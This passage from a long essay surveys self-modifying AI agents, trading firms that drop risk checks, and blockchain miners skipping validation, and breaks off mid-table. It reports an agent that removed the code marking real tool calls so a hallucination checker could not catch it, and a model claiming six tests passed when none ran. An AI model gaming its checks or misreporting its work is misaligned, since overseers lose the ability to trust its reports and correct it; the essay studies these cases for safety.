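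A Gödel machine can adopt only the improvements it can prove within its limits of time and memory, which in practice rules out nearly everything. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a tool for running tests. It sounds useful to any coding agent, but it may confuse one whose model learned to work with a different tool, and no proof could settle in advance whether it would.

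Schmidhuber considered what the machine would do in a hurry. In his example, it is eight in the evening, the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can quickly prove that it should leave now, so it makes that small change to its plans and puts off the rest. Even with the deadline, it makes only changes it has proved it should make.

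However, the design does not protect the proof searcher for its own sake. If all the reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete the searcher to save time. Schmidhuber calls such environments uninteresting, but a race that rewards only speed is somewhat similar. A Gödel machine with good enough axioms about its rivals could in principle prove that it should stop checking.

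### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built, replaces the proof with a test. It works on coding agents, and each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first holds a single agent. A high score improves an agent's chances and having many working offspring reduces them, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
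2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a feature to add to itself.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten tasks, to show that it can still edit code, and then 50 more if it passes. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two takes another 140.
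5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise it discards the agent.

The language model inside the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, stays the same, so only the tools and working methods change. A new agent doesn't need to beat its parent to enter the archive. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their own parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have excluded them.

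After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Current agents do far better. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks with two rounds running at once, so writing and testing each new agent took roughly eight hours.

The system selected agents for their ability to solve tasks and to keep editing code. It did not test for safety, but selection still produced agents that did more checking. One new editing tool, which many later agents inherited, replaces a piece of text only if that text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise it returns an error, so a failure that would have been silent is reported, as in the program Althoubi studied. Other agents began to make several attempts at a task and have a second model choose the best. The extra work did not lower their scores,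 because speed did not affect the score within a time limit. If the system had favoured the first agent to reach a given score, these slower habits might not have lasted.

### The missing markers

Zhang and colleagues also gave the system a different goal, to stop agents from inventing tool results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did this when its input grew very long, writing a command and its supposed output as ordinary text without running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

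To detect this, the agents' code added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. A program checked the model's own text for these markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent tried three tasks and could score up to 2 points, one for showing no invented results and one for using tools in every call to the model.

One agent reached 1.67 honestly, after a series of changes that included deleting invented results from its text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, having removed the code that added the markers despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the checking program could no longer recognise invented results, even if the model kept inventing them.

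This is close to the fourth way of losing a check, in which an agent edits it out of itself. It doesn't show that the agent meant to cheat. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which is also what an agent tidying up its logs might write. Selection would have favoured the change in either case, because it raised the score. (The broken repair genes of mutator bacteria, by contrast, spread because of other mutations that came with them.)

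Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. But they couldn't hide the markers, because those had to be in the code that the agents were free to rewrite. A reseller has the same problem if its purchasing agent writes the log that shows whether the agent looked up sellers.

### What agents lose as they improve

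An agent can also lose good habits that nobody is measuring. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared agents before and after they retrained their own model, accumulated memories, acquired tools or reorganised their workflow.

The four models in the first retrained group learned by setting themselves coding problems and solving them, and all became less safe. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Before this training, the two models specialised in coding refused about a third of requests for malicious code; afterwards, they refused 0.6% and 5.0%. Shao and colleagues repeated this kind of training, testing the models every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

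SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, also trains itself on tasks chosen based on its failures. Shao and colleagues tested the published model on RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risks in computer use, and found that its rate of unsafe completions had risen from 39.5% to 55.3%. According to an appendix to their paper, the rate for phishing websites rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, while the rate for tasks involving "I'm not a robot" tests fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Judging by the percentages, some categories probably had only around ten tasks, so these changes are less reliable than the overall one.

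A better-trained agent may complete more unsafe tasks simply because it completes more tasks of every kind. But Shao and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, and the rate of unsafe intent rose in most categories too. The trained agent also carried out some harmful instructions that the original agent refused.

The memory test used SE-Agent, a similarly named coding system. It spent three rounds fixing bugs and writing down strategies that had worked. With those notes in its input, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4% without them, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

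Another memory test simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds. The agent behaved safely until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. A purchasing agent could likewise learn to skip lookups from one lucky purchase made without one. If its memory also recorded deals it had lost to a rival while checking, those losses would give it another reason to skip them.

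The tool tests come closest to showing a skipped check. In 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking a file, and could save the tool it had made. It then got a similar job in which a carelessly made tool would be dangerous. Averaged over eight models, agents did the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time. In about half of these failures the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary precautions.

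Agents also adopted tools from outside. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to turn each one into a tool. The best model refused 7.28% of the samples. However, the instructions told the models to read mainly the project's description and treat the code as reference, which steered them away from the check that would have found the malicious code.

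A program called AFlow revised a model's workflow for solving coding problems over 20 rounds. The winning workflow generated three answers and selected one. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step favoured more detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each path:

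| What changed | Remedy | Measure | Before the change | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Extra safety training | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Instruction to treat memories as reference only | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Outside tools | Instruction to judge a project's safety first | Refusals of malicious projects | Not applicable | 7.28% | 69.0% |
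| Workflow | Instruction to consider safety when selecting | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Asking for a check produced the only large improvement. The other remedies left the agents less safe than they were at the start.

These agents changed to do better at tasks or get better ratings, and none had a rival. The results therefore show that improvement on one measure can erode something else even without competition. Shao and colleagues recommend testing changes against safety cases before they go live, but didn't try this.

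### Testing changes before adoption

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did build such a gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. When their agent fails at something, it writes itself a new rule. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, then replays up to three past failures and up to two past successes with the rule in force. The program keeps the rule if at least one failure improves by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no measured score drops by that much.

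Over 16 runs with four models, the gate used replays to reject 383 rules and accept 420. Of the rejected rules, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. These were about a third of all the rules that fixed their target. An agent that kept every rule that solved its latest problem would have adopted all 211.

Some of those 211 may have been false alarms, because an agent can do worse on a second attempt by chance. But the gate must also have missed some harm, because it checked at most two past successes. In one set of tasks it couldn't replay anything, so it judged rules by whether the failure recurred in the next few sessions, and it rejected none of them.

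Rules that pass the gate individually can still do harm together. In one run, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the agent went from slightly better than an unmodified copy to slightly worse. The gate also replayed stored cases with all the rules active, but it could not detect a small decline spread over many tasks.

Agents with the gate scored higher than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically significant. Tayebati and colleagues didn't run agents that adopted rules without testing them, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from the gate. The full system cost 1.72 times as much as the unmodified agent and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long, a delay large enough to matter in a race. Most of the delay came from evaluating the agent's work after every turn, which an operator could do less often.

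Luck is another reason to test carefully. A change that makes no difference will beat the old version nearly half the time on a small, noisy test, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps every apparent winner will keep some useless ones. *PACE* (2026) found that between 30% and 100% of the changes small agents adopted this way were not real improvements. Its remedy is to compare the old and new versions on identical questions and adopt a change only when the evidence passes a threshold, which cut the rate to about zero. Testing stops as soon as the answer is clear, so a full test isn't always needed.

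Several other proposals deal with long series of changes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with statistical evidence and sets one limit on the risk of error for the whole series. A stricter limit admits fewer bad changes but rejects more good ones and takes more resources to apply. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) derives a rule that, with high probability, accepts only real improvements, but the rule needs fresh reference data after each adopted change, so checking takes further work every time. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends repeating old tests after later updates.

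In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) propose that a robot which keeps learning after delivery should maximise its usefulness minus two penalties, one for losing old skills and one for changing faster than anyone can verify the changes. Competition from a rival would add a third penalty, for changing too slowly, which would conflict with the second.

### Rivals with optional tests

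None of these studies both puts self-modifying agents in competition and lets them decide whether to test their changes. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine compete to become parents, but the surrounding program runs the tests, so no agent can gain by skipping them.

The closest experiment is *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a tournament in which eight language models wrote programs that competed in six games, including poker and a tank battle. In each of 15 rounds, the two opposing models could each spend up to 30 turns editing their programs before the programs played. The models edited these programs, not themselves, but their only memory between rounds was the notes they left among the program's files. The instructions suggested trying out new versions in simulated games or writing tests, but didn't require either.

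The agents often made changes without testing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 validated its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so in only about 20%. GPT-5, which was also one of the competitors, classified the rounds from the logs, and Yang and colleagues compared its classifications with their own on 100 logs.

Time pressure probably doesn't explain the skipped tests. A model lost nothing by using all 30 of its turns, since its rival couldn't act until both had finished, yet o3 typically stopped after about 15. Untested changes also remained a major cause of failure when models faced a fixed series of programs written by people, which suggests that models skip tests even when their opponent doesn't adapt. But every condition included an opponent, so the rates don't show whether competition increased or reduced testing.

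Testing didn't clearly help agents win, either. On the tournament's rating scale, o3 scored 1343, just behind GPT-5 at 1360 and Sonnet 4.5 at 1389, although it tested less than half as often as they did. Gemini 2.5 Pro tested about as rarely as o3 and scored 1125. An operator who chose models by their results would have had little reason to prefer those that tested more often. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

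With modest changes, CodeClash could properly test whether competition makes models skip checks. In one condition, the same models could improve a program alone towards a target score. In another, the first to submit could gain an advantage. The existing logs might also show whether a model tests less after losing a round, much as players in the urn games did.

### Adopt now or test first

An agent that skips the check on a change to itself puts every later purchase at risk until someone notices, whereas skipping the check on a single purchase risks only that purchase. The agent therefore has more reason to test changes to itself than individual actions, although pressure from a rival can still outweigh that reason.

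Suppose an upgrade earns the purchasing agent an extra $2 per purchase if it is sound and loses $5 per purchase if it is faulty. One upgrade in three is faulty, as in Tayebati and colleagues' replays, and testing an upgrade delays its adoption by 100 purchases. By adopting at once, the agent gains an average of 2/3 × $2 × 100 = $133 during the time it would have spent testing. If it doesn't notice a faulty upgrade for N purchases, it loses an average of 1/3 × $5 × N. Testing first is better if N is above 80.

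Now suppose a rival already has a sound version of the upgrade, and takes business worth $4 per purchase from the agent until the agent catches up. The agent then forgoes $6 instead of $2 on each purchase it makes while testing a sound upgrade, and the threshold rises to 240 purchases. A fault that the operator would notice after 150 purchases justified testing before the rival appeared, but no longer does.

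The usual reply to worries about faulty changes is that software can go back to an earlier version. Schmidhuber's earlier systems made changes first and later undid any that hadn't been followed by faster gains in reward. Tayebati and colleagues' agents keep their rules as text outside the model, so an operator can read and remove them. In the example, good monitoring and a quick rollback reduce N, and if N is below 80, the agent does better to adopt a change first and test it later. That policy is sensible with or without a rival when faults show up quickly and do little harm.

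Staged release helps when faults take time to show. Suppose an operator makes 100 purchases a day, one seller in fifty is a fraud, and each fraud takes a week to discover. If an upgrade has dropped the lookup and nobody has noticed, the agent will pay about 14 fraudsters in that week. If the operator gives the new version only 5% of purchases, it will pay fewer than one on average. The drawback is that a sound upgrade also handles only 5% of purchases at first, while a rival that skips staged release uses it for all of them.

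Rollback also depends on someone noticing the fault, and a change can remove the means of noticing it, as happened with the agent without markers. If each untested change has a 1% chance of disabling the agent's tests, there is about a 40% chance that the tests will be disabled within 50 changes. Any later changes then go untested, even if the operator never decided to drop a check. Keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them prevents this, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Tayebati and colleagues let the agent control which changes are kept.

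According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two newer systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another newer system, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. Testing each new tool would delay the task, so a rival working on the same task would put pressure on the agent to skip both these tests and the checks on its work on the task.

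Even with a perfect record of versions, an operator can restore only the agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes its own statistical gate, notes that rollback can't undo irreversible actions in the outside world. An operator can put the seller lookup back in a minute, but that won't recover the $4,000 the agent paid for laptops that don't exist. Hurried changes to trading code carry the same risk, and the losses can happen much faster.

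## Automated trading and its risk checks

Stock and futures trading has been largely automated for about two decades. A trading algorithm reads prices, decides what to buy or sell, and sends the order without a person approving it. It is therefore an agent, though usually a much simpler one than a language model. By 2009, algorithms accounted for about 70% of trading in US shares, according to an estimate in the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). Some firms that run these algorithms have dropped risk checks and explained why.

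### From the trading firm to the exchange

An order can be checked in three places. The trading firm can check it before sending it. If the firm is not a member of the exchange, it has to send the order through a broker that is, and the broker can check it too. The exchange can then check the order before passing it to the matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers.

Suppose an algorithm should buy 500 shares at about $20 each, but a bug makes it order 500,000 shares, worth $10 million. A size limit of 10,000 shares would stop the order in any of the three places. If the bug instead makes the algorithm offer $200 a share, a price limit, which compares the order with the current market, would stop it. If the bug makes the algorithm send the correct order 1,000 times, each order passes both checks. Only a limit on the number of orders, or an exposure limit that adds up what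 the firm has bought and could still buy, would stop the series.

A firm's exposure is harder for an exchange to check than its individual orders. Clark and Ranjan (2011), in *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, interviewed managers at five exchanges. All five limited the size of orders and the number of messages a firm could send. Four rejected orders too far from the market price, and the fifth had a similar feature. But only one offered position limits, which were optional, and only one limited the dollar value a firm could trade. Exchange staff explained that a firm that had sold heavily on their exchange might have bought just as much on another.

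### Races won by microseconds

Each check takes time, and in trading a very short delay can be enough to lose a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured how short in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. They studied races over out-of-date offers. If a seller is offering shares at £10.00 when news lifts their value to £10.01, fast firms try to buy at the old price while the seller tries to cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first to arrive succeeds. Ordinary market data leave out the messages that failed, but the researchers had those too, so they could see who lost and by how much time.

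Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. These races made up about 22% of trading volume. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly later than the first losing one, because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

A check that takes a few microseconds could determine who wins a race like this. The average prize is only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money, judging by the price a second later. But the FTSE 100 has about 54,000 races a day, so a firm that won a fifth of them would earn about £5.4 million over 250 trading days. By the break-even rule, a check that halved the firm's wins would still be worthwhile if it prevented a £300 million error more often than about once every 110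 years.

A firm sees lost races every minute but can't easily know how often such an error would happen. Using the same software in many markets increases both the number of races a firm can lose and its chances of making the error. Aquilina and colleagues didn't record which firms ran checks, so their data can't show whether the winners had skipped any.

### Fewer checks for some strategies

The best evidence that trading firms drop checks to save time comes from the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012). The Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 technology vendors, brokers, proprietary trading firms (which trade with their own money), exchanges and clearing houses (which settle trades). Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did so to reduce latency.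 This amounts to competitive pressure, because a delay of microseconds costs a trader money mainly when somebody else acts in the meantime.

Some firms also hurried changes to their software. A few said they created new strategies by adjusting old code and put them to work within minutes. The Chicago Fed doesn't say whether they rushed to beat rivals. One firm added pre-trade checks after an algorithm ran out of control. But someone introduced another bug while fixing the faulty code, and a second algorithm ran out of control.

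Such accidents were more common than the researchers had expected. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms, two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange had had at least one errant algorithm. The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes.

The sample was small, however. Five brokers, five exchanges and four clearing organisations took part, according to the papers on each group, including *How Do Clearing Organizations Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012). That leaves perhaps twenty interviews with vendors and trading firms combined, so the two-thirds figure could be based on only a handful of interviews. The findings also rely on firms' own accounts. A firm has little reason to claim falsely that it runs fewer checks, but it might prefer to blame latency rather than carelessness.

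The Chicago Fed's interviews included no comparison group of firms without fast rivals, so they can't show how many more checks the same firms would have run in a slower market. The Chicago Fed also doesn't report whether the firms with fewer checks had more errant algorithms.

People, not algorithms, chose to drop these checks. An algorithm of this kind sends its order whether or not a check is in place, and doesn't weigh the check against a lost trade. The Chicago Fed pointed out in 2010 that people decide how to program and test these systems and when to switch them on. The interviews are therefore evidence about operators who remove checks, but little evidence about what an agent would do if it could choose.

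Removing a risk check to gain speed has contributed to at least one large loss. In February 2008, a rogue trader at the futures broker MF Global placed orders outside normal hours and lost $141.5 million. The firm had removed trade limits to make trading faster.

Operators also switch off checks for other reasons. *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2012) gives a secondhand account of a trading firm that was selling itself to another in October 2008. As a test, the buyer asked the firm to turn off its risk system near the market close. The system had been blocking an unnoticed fault. In about 40 seconds, the firm bought $17–18 million of securities, and it then couldn't provide the required collateral. Its broker had to take over the positions, so the harm spread to another company.

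### Relying on someone else's check

A firm may feel safer dropping its own check if it expects the broker or the exchange to catch any mistake. Staff at one exchange told Clark and Ranjan that some proprietary firms and some brokers had no pre-trade checks and relied entirely on the exchange's. But at another exchange, market makers, which are firms that continually offer to buy and sell, could set some of the exchange's limits themselves, and staff said that most set them too loosely to give any protection.

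Suppose the firm, the broker and the exchange each miss one faulty order in ten, and their misses are unrelated. Only one faulty order in 1,000 gets past all three. If the firm and the broker both leave the checking to the exchange, each saves a few microseconds, but one faulty order in ten reaches the market, a hundred times as many as with all three checks.

The Chicago Fed also reported that at times nobody could see a trading firm's full exposure. A firm might use several brokers, trade on several exchanges and settle through several clearing houses, and some firms couldn't calculate their own total. Relying on the next company in the chain to check exposure is especially risky, because that company may have less information than the firm that sent the order.

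One vendor told Clark, Ranjan and colleagues that some clearing brokers had let customers manage their own risk limits to compete for business (*What Tools Do Vendors Provide to Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, 2011). Another vendor disagreed, believing that some limits on price and size were always in place. A broker that clears a trade has to pay if the customer can't, so giving a customer loose limits also puts the broker's money at risk.

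### Naked access and the market access rule

In sponsored access, a broker lets a customer send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity, bypassing the broker's systems. Sponsored access with no pre-trade checks is called unfiltered or naked access. It saves the customer time, but the broker remains legally responsible for orders it may not know about.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) quotes an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily trading in US shares. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place orders worth $720 million. In September 2008, mistaken orders from a single participant had already helped drive Google's share price down by as much as 93%.

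The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, which most brokers had to follow from July 2011. Before an order reaches the exchange, it must pass through the broker's checks, which must be designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, look erroneous or break trading rules. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to its customers. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

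The SEC accepted that the rule would probably make trading slower and more expensive. It also reasoned that the rule should bind all brokers because some had refused to offer naked access due to the risk, and without a rule they might have had to offer it to keep up with competitors.

Interviews with brokers suggest this pressure was real. One told Clark and Ranjan that it had lost customers to brokers that offered naked access or ran fewer checks. After the SEC announced the rule, one broker gained customers who used to have naked access elsewhere. Some customers began choosing brokers for other services, such as connections to foreign exchanges, because they would now face checks at any broker.

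This is the closest the interviews come to comparing the same market with and without a reward for skipping checks. It rests on one or two brokers, and two others said the rule had made no difference to them. The interviews took place before brokers had to comply. Still, the customers seem to have moved for the reason the theory predicts, which is that they had less to gain from a careless broker under a rule requiring every broker to check.

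The rule requires checks to be "reasonably designed" but leaves the details to brokers, so some checks can be stricter or faster than others. Brokers warned Clark and Ranjan that if regulators didn't specify the checks, trading firms would move to whichever broker had the fewest. A broker can also attract customers by running the same checks faster than its competitors.

### What was missing at Knight Capital

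The market access rule had been in force for a year when Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code in its order router. This system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.
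2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. It didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers.
4. On 1 August, the signal activated Power Peg on that server. With no working counter, the server kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals.

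Knight had received 212 small customer orders that used the signal. Its router turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it, although other parts of its system looked for erroneous orders. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding that limit didn't stop new orders. Knight also had no automatic limit on the whole firm's exposure. Staff had to watch its positions on a screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

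Knight also didn't require a second person to review the installation, and it had no written plan for an emergency. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the company hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

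Ordinary carelessness explains most of this better than competition does. The SEC didn't cite speed as the reason for any of the gaps. Checking the eight servers a second time would have taken little time and wouldn't have slowed any orders. The untested code had been there for seven years. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

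Latency might explain the missing checks inside the router, since every order would have had to wait for them, but the SEC did not give this as a reason in its findings. Competition to be ready for a launch could also have played a part. The new code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme that the SEC approved on 3 July and that opened on 1 August, and a broker that wasn't ready on the first day could have lost orders to one that was. But Knight installed the code in stages over several days, which doesn't look like a last-minute rush.

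Knight's own losses gave it a strong reason to run the checks. Its trades also helped some other traders and hurt others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

### Rules and enforcement up to 2026

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the error had already cost the firm. If the prospect of losing hundreds of millions hadn't led Knight to check its router, the prospect of a $12 million fine probably wouldn't have either. Regular inspections might have led it to do so if they had found the gaps before the accident.

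The rule is still in force. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025) reports that the SEC extended its record-keeping requirements in September 2025 without changing them. Another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees futures exchanges. RegAlert's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020) describes the CFTC's July 2020 proposal that exchanges apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders. The CFTC adopted the requirement that December.

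In a recent case, a broker had risk checks in place, but some were too weak. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* covers failings at TD Securities and its predecessor, Cowen, from November 2021 to April 2026, including a limit based on a share's average daily trading volume that was too high. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which appears to describe the same case, reports that for shares above $50, the broker's price check allowed orders up to 5% away from the market, although the exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous trade was 3%. An order 4% away could therefore pass the check and produce a trade that the exchange might treat as clearly erroneous. The broker also had no system for reviewing cases where its traders overrode a warning.

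A race for speed doesn't explain the loose limit, because comparing a price with a 5% limit takes as long as comparing it with a 3% limit. But a looser limit blocks fewer orders, which traders and customers may prefer.

If an AI agent trades on a US exchange through a broker, the market access rule requires the broker to check the agent's orders just as it would check a person's. The agent could still skip checks of its own, such as confirming a news report before trading on it.

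Language models are also too slow for races like those in London. The 8-bit model in Kang and colleagues' simulated stock exchange had a response time about 100,000 times the usual winning margin in London, so a ten-microsecond risk check would make no practical difference to its speed. Coding agents could give firms more reason to cut slower checks, such as software testing. If an agent can write a new trading strategy in minutes, testing makes up most of the delay before the firm can use it.

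### Which remedies take away the advantage

Some remedies remove the advantage of skipping a check, while others only make checks faster or accidents smaller. Suppose firms A and B react to the same news. If neither checked its order, A's would arrive 8 microseconds before B's. But A runs a check that takes 10 microseconds and B doesn't, so B's order arrives 2 microseconds before A's.

| Arrangement | Outcome | What A would gain by dropping its check |
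|---|---|---|
| No remedy | B wins by 2 microseconds | Victory |
| The exchange runs the check on every order, and A relies on it | A wins by 8 microseconds | Nothing, since A can't avoid the exchange's check |
| A uses faster hardware that checks in 1 microsecond | A wins by 7 microseconds | One more microsecond |
| Both firms have a kill switch | B wins by 2 microseconds | Victory |
| The exchange delays all orders equally | B wins by 2 microseconds | Victory |
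| The exchange holds an auction every millisecond | Speed rarely matters | An earlier auction about 1% of the time |

In the CFTC Technology Advisory Committee's *Recommendations on Pre-Trade Practices for Trading Firms, Clearing Firms and Exchanges* (2011), a subcommittee explained the case for compulsory exchange checks. Firms that use an optional check put themselves at a disadvantage, which disappears if the exchange requires the check of everyone. The subcommittee's members came mainly from exchanges, a broker and a trading firm, so they were describing a problem in their own industry.

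However, a compulsory exchange check delays A and B equally, so A still loses to B by 2 microseconds if it keeps its own check. The rule could therefore encourage firms to rely on the exchange's check alone, even though the exchange can't see their total exposure. Exchanges also compete for fast traders, so one that adds slow checks might lose business. For this reason, the subcommittee wanted the same requirements for every kind of trading venue, along with separate checks at trading firms and brokers.

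Faster hardware shortens the delay a check causes but doesn't eliminate it. The time saved can be enough to make a check worthwhile, but the benefit may not last if rivals speed up too. Aquilina and colleagues note that traders measured their races in milliseconds a decade earlier and had since moved to microseconds and even nanoseconds. A one-microsecond check matters little when the usual margin is 8 microseconds, but it would decide a race with a margin of half a microsecond.

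A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and stops it from sending more. It doesn't slow normal trading, so competition gives firms no reason to go without one. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so stopping after five minutes might have saved it roughly $400 million. But somebody has to notice the problem first. The Chicago Fed describes a US trading firm that became insolvent in 2003 within 16 seconds of an employee switching on an algorithm, and took 47 minutes to realise it. Automatic switches can act sooner. However, a kill switch also makes errors less costly, which gives a firm less reason to run the pre-trade checks that would prevent them.

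Speed bumps are deliberate delays at an exchange, and their effect depends on whose orders they slow down. An equal delay for everyone leaves the order of arrival unchanged, as in the table. If the exchange delays attempts to buy at an old price but not the seller's cancellation, the seller has time to withdraw the offer. Firms then have fewer out-of-date offers to race for, so they gain less by skipping checks. Aquilina and colleagues list five exchanges that proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019.

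Batch auctions come closest to removing the advantage. The exchange collects orders for a short, fixed interval and then matches them all at a single price, so the order of arrival within the interval doesn't matter. With a one-millisecond interval, a ten-microsecond check would make an order miss its auction only about once in a hundred times. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that eliminate these races would reduce investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17%. They didn't study whether firms would also run more checks. Exchanges may have little interest in finding out, since they make money by selling fast connections and data.

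Batch auctions wouldn't remove the incentive to skip checks that take longer than the interval between auctions, such as testing new code or having a second person review its installation. A firm that starts using a profitable strategy a day before its rivals would still gain a day's profit. To remove that advantage, regulators would have to require the same testing of every firm.

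## Blockchain software that skips validation

Most of the evidence on dropped checks in trading comes from interviews. The evidence from blockchains is more direct, because a blockchain is a public ledger and some skipped checks leave a trace in it.

Many independent computers keep copies of a blockchain and add transactions to it in batches called blocks, each referring to the one before. In Bitcoin, computers called miners race to add the next block by guessing answers to a mathematical puzzle. The first to succeed announces its block and collects new coins and fees. The other miners should validate that block, which means checking that it follows the rules, before they build on it. If it breaks a rule, miners that validate will reject it and every block on top of it, so a miner that built on it gets nothing for its work. No person approves these steps, so mining software is a simple kind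 of competing agent.

### The verifier's dilemma

Validating a block earns a miner nothing and delays it in the race to mine the next one. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues named this the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). The dilemma is more serious in Ethereum than in Bitcoin because Ethereum transactions can run programs, which a miner has to run again to validate the transactions.

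A miner that builds on an invalid block loses money only because other miners validate the block and reject it, so the penalty for skipping validation weakens as more miners skip. By contrast, a fraudulent seller costs a reseller $4,000 even if nobody else looks sellers up.

Alharby, Castagna Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, calculated what a miner gains by skipping when every block is valid. Suppose the miners that validate have a share V of all computing power, validation takes time t, and blocks arrive every T on average. Their share of the rewards falls from V to

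V × T / (T + (1 − V)t)

In the main example, ten miners have equal mining power and one doesn't validate. Validation takes 3.18 seconds and blocks arrive every 12.42 seconds. The nine miners that validate together earn 87.8% of the rewards instead of 90%, and the one that doesn't earns 12.2% instead of 10%.

A rougher calculation shows where the extra income comes from. While the others validate, the tenth miner mines almost alone and has about a 2.6% chance of finding a block in those 3.18 seconds. If it doesn't, it competes on equal terms and wins a tenth of the time, which adds 9.7 percentage points, for a total of 12.3%.

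Validation takes longer for larger blocks. Ethereum measures the computing work in a block in units called gas, and in 2020 it limited each block to about 8 million. Alharby and colleagues timed some 324,000 transactions on a desktop computer and estimated that a block of that size takes 0.23 seconds to validate, compared with 3.18 seconds for one of 128 million. They then simulated larger blocks and two remedies. For a miner with a tenth of the computing power, skipping validation changed its income by roughly these amounts:

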